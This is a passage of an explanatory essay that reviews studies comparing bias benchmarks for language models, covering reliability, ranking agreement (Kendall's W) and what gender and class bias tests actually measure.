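*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues, 2021) compared internal scores for masked language models with the models' bias in predicting people's occupations from their biographies. Some scores correlated strongly with that bias, while CrowS-Pairs correlated less strongly. But the comparison used only five models, and with so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The paper also found that trivial changes in wording made internal scores disagree. "There is the ___"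 and "The ___ is there" contain the same words and should add nothing about gender, yet scores based on a vector for the whole sentence were slightly negatively correlated between the two.

### Ten instruments on ten models

Tests of behaviour measure a model's outputs directly, so they don't require an inference from its vectors to how it behaves in use. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) examined whether such tests agree with one another. They ran ten instruments, each a complete test with its own items and scoring, on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large. The instruments all concerned gender and occupations and had 268 items in total. Each model answered every item three times at a temperature of 0.

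Two well-known tests were saturated, meaning nearly all models gave the same neutral answer. On BBQ, the models mostly answered "unknown". On BiasAsker, where models compare groups, the median model answered "equal" 98 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash was the exception, at 45 per cent.

The table shows the other eight. The size is the average absolute value across models. The direction keeps the sign, which is positive when answers favour men or match a stereotype and negative when they favour women. The next column shows how often the direction stayed the same when Guey and colleagues resampled the items.

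| Instrument | What the model does | Size | Direction | Same direction | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imagined person | 0.57 | 0.57 | 100% | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 100% | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 95% | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Says whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | 0.27 | 98% | 0.57 |
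| OpinionQA | Answers survey questions about work | 0.19 | 0.19 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Reference Letters | Writes letters of recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | 52% | Below 0 |
| BOLD | Continues a text | 0.06 | −0.04 | 90% | Below 0 |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 | 51% | Below 0 |

Guey and colleagues conclude that all eight instruments detect bias, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for each size excludes zero. That test is too easy to pass, because removing the sign before averaging turns random errors into positive numbers, as with Sun's coin flips. The interval would therefore exclude zero for almost any set of noisy scores. Discrim-Eval passes even though its average direction is 0.00 and its direction changed in about half of the resamples. The evidence of bias is much better for the five instruments at the top of the table, whose direction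 rarely or never changed.

The direction of the measured bias depended on the test format. When models wrote freely or interpreted a pronoun, their answers tended to follow stereotypes. When they had to pick a candidate or take a side on a statement, they tended to favour women, which fits the preference for female applicants that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring decisions. But only two tests, BiasLab and the Hiring test, leaned towards women, and Guey and colleagues built both. OpinionQA is an exception to the pattern, since it also makes models choose an answer but leans the other way.

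The pattern was even stronger for social class. In the Hiring test, models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions, but their free descriptions of people leaned slightly towards the stereotype. The pattern did not hold for age, where models favoured younger candidates in the Hiring test and leaned against the stereotype in BiasLab.

Guey and colleagues ranked the models by the size of their bias on each of the eight instruments. They left out Claude Sonnet 4 because it refused every Hiring item, on the ground that it couldn't decide from names alone. For the other nine models, the agreement between rankings (Kendall's W) was 0.07. Random rankings averaged 0.12, and significance required a W above 0.23, so the instruments agreed no better than chance (p = 0.83). Dropping BiasLab left W almost unchanged, at 0.08.

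Mistral Large had the largest bias of any model on Marked Personas, BiasLab, Reference Letters and WinoBias, but the best score on the Hiring test, 0.00. A buyer comparing the models could therefore have ranked it first or last, depending on the test.

The rankings for social class did not agree significantly more than chance predicts (W = 0.10, p = 0.82). Those for age did (W = 0.32, p = 0.012), but only seven models had complete results, and the agreement was no longer significant when Guey and colleagues removed the instruments on which models barely differed.

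### Noise or different quantities

The instruments may all measure the same bias but too noisily to rank similar models, or each may measure something different, in which case they would disagree even without noise. Guey and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by adding six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. If the original models were too alike, a more varied group should give clearer results.

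Reliability rose for several instruments, from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. Agreement between the instruments did not rise. Across the six that Guey and colleagues ran on both groups of models, W was 0.16 for the original models, 0.13 for all sixteen and 0.11 for the six weaker models alone, and none of these values was significant. Only two of the six instruments rated the weaker group as more biased. Guey and colleagues take this as evidence, though not proof, that the instruments measure different things.

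However, the published reliabilities suggest that noise alone could explain most of these results. Kendall's W follows from the average rank correlation between instruments:

W = (1 + (number of instruments − 1) × average correlation) / number of instruments

Even if the eight instruments all measured exactly the same thing, the study would probably have found no significant agreement. With their published reliabilities, counting negative ones as zero, the formula for two noisy measures gives an average correlation of only about 0.10. W would then be about 0.21, below the 0.23 needed for significance.

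The same problem affects the larger group. Even after the improvement, three of the six instruments had reliabilities of 0.71, 0.22 and 0.13. If the other three stayed near zero, W should be about 0.21 for instruments that measure the same thing and about 0.17 for unrelated ones. Sixteen models are far too few to distinguish these two values. Running the two most reliable instruments, WinoBias and Hiring, on the weaker models might have given a clearer answer, but Guey and colleagues didn't do this.

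These estimates are rough because the reliabilities are uncertain. Each instrument had only 12 to 40 items, and the 95 per cent interval for the Hiring test runs from −0.54 to 0.97. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all the instruments from their published descriptions, so some of the noise may come from the rebuilt versions.

Part of the disagreement may also come from removing the sign. By size of bias, WinoBias and Hiring put the nine models in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. If one keeps the sign and ranks the models from most female-favouring to most male-favouring, the correlation is about 0.5, close to the 0.56 that one would expect from two such noisy measures of the same thing. (Both correlations come from the published scores and don't appear in the paper. With nine models, neither is significant.)

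The two instruments may therefore measure the same tendency but have different zero points. If the hiring format pushes every model towards women, a model that strongly favours men on WinoBias will look neutral, and a nearly neutral one will look biased towards women. Mistral Large and GPT-5.2 fit this description. Across all eight instruments, keeping the sign raised W to 0.21 (p = 0.09). Guey and colleagues discount this result because it shows agreement about which models favour women more, not about which are most biased, but a buyer might want to know both. The idea of different zero points rests on one pair of instruments picked out after the fact, which is only enough reason to test it on new models.

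*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that bias tests measure different things. It reports a much larger comparison, with 56 benchmarks run on 53 models, from very small ones to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, and up to 1,000 items per benchmark. Correlations between the model rankings on different bias benchmarks were often close to zero or negative. Noise is a less likely explanation here because the study used more items and a wider range of models.

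Desai and colleagues found that model rankings followed the design of the benchmark more than the group it concerned. A model's result on BBQ's gender items predicted its result on BBQ's race items better than it predicted the model's result on another benchmark's gender items. If gender bias were a single quantity, the reverse should be true.

They also found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.23). One can see why from an item in which Maria and John often go to the gym together and the model must say who is strong. The text doesn't include this information, so the right choice is "not answerable". A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish the two.

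Bias may have many parts that need not correlate, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the bias benchmarks are badly made. Their analysis doesn't control for general ability, which affects results on many benchmarks and could explain some of the link between BBQ and reasoning.

A smaller study, *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025), traced one disagreement to a specific cause. Berrayana and colleagues compared five models using BBQ, a judge model and a sentiment classifier, with the same list of nationalities for all three. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ but second with the judge. In one BBQ item, a British friend is rude to all the guests at an event, and the question asks who is a rude guest. Llama replied that the question could not be answered. BBQ counts this as wrong, but the judge and the sentiment classifier tended to reward such caution.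 Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings only by eye, and five models are too few to show how common this kind of disagreement is.

### Audits that rank models

The two explanations have different consequences for people who use bias tests to choose between models. Guey and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, which requires bias assessments of recruitment systems, and a New York City law that requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools. Neither law strictly requires a ranking, but buyers increasingly ask which model scores best.

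If noise is the main problem, longer tests would help. The general form of the Spearman–Brown formula gives the factor by which a test must grow to raise its reliability from r to a target R:

factor = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

To reach a reliability of 0.8 on models this similar, the Hiring test would need about 38 items instead of 12, Marked Personas about 248 instead of 40, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These figures are only illustrative because the starting values are so uncertain. Averaging the results of several instruments would also reduce the noise.

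If the instruments measure different things, longer tests would make each ranking more stable without making the rankings agree. An average would depend on which instruments it included and how it weighted them. An employer who wants to screen applicants with a model would do better to test it on a task that closely resembles screening, and someone who wants help writing references would do better to test it on letters. BBQ accuracy would be a poor choice for either purpose, although Desai and colleagues found that it is often the only bias result in recent announcements of commercial models.

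Guey and colleagues also suggest ranking only models with large gaps in capability. Their results give this little support, since the instruments agreed no better on the weaker models. Their proposal to report refusals separately is easier to defend. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose between equal candidates on the basis of their names, which was arguably the right response, but this removed it from the ranking. If refusals were instead counted as unbiased answers, a model that refused everything would score well.
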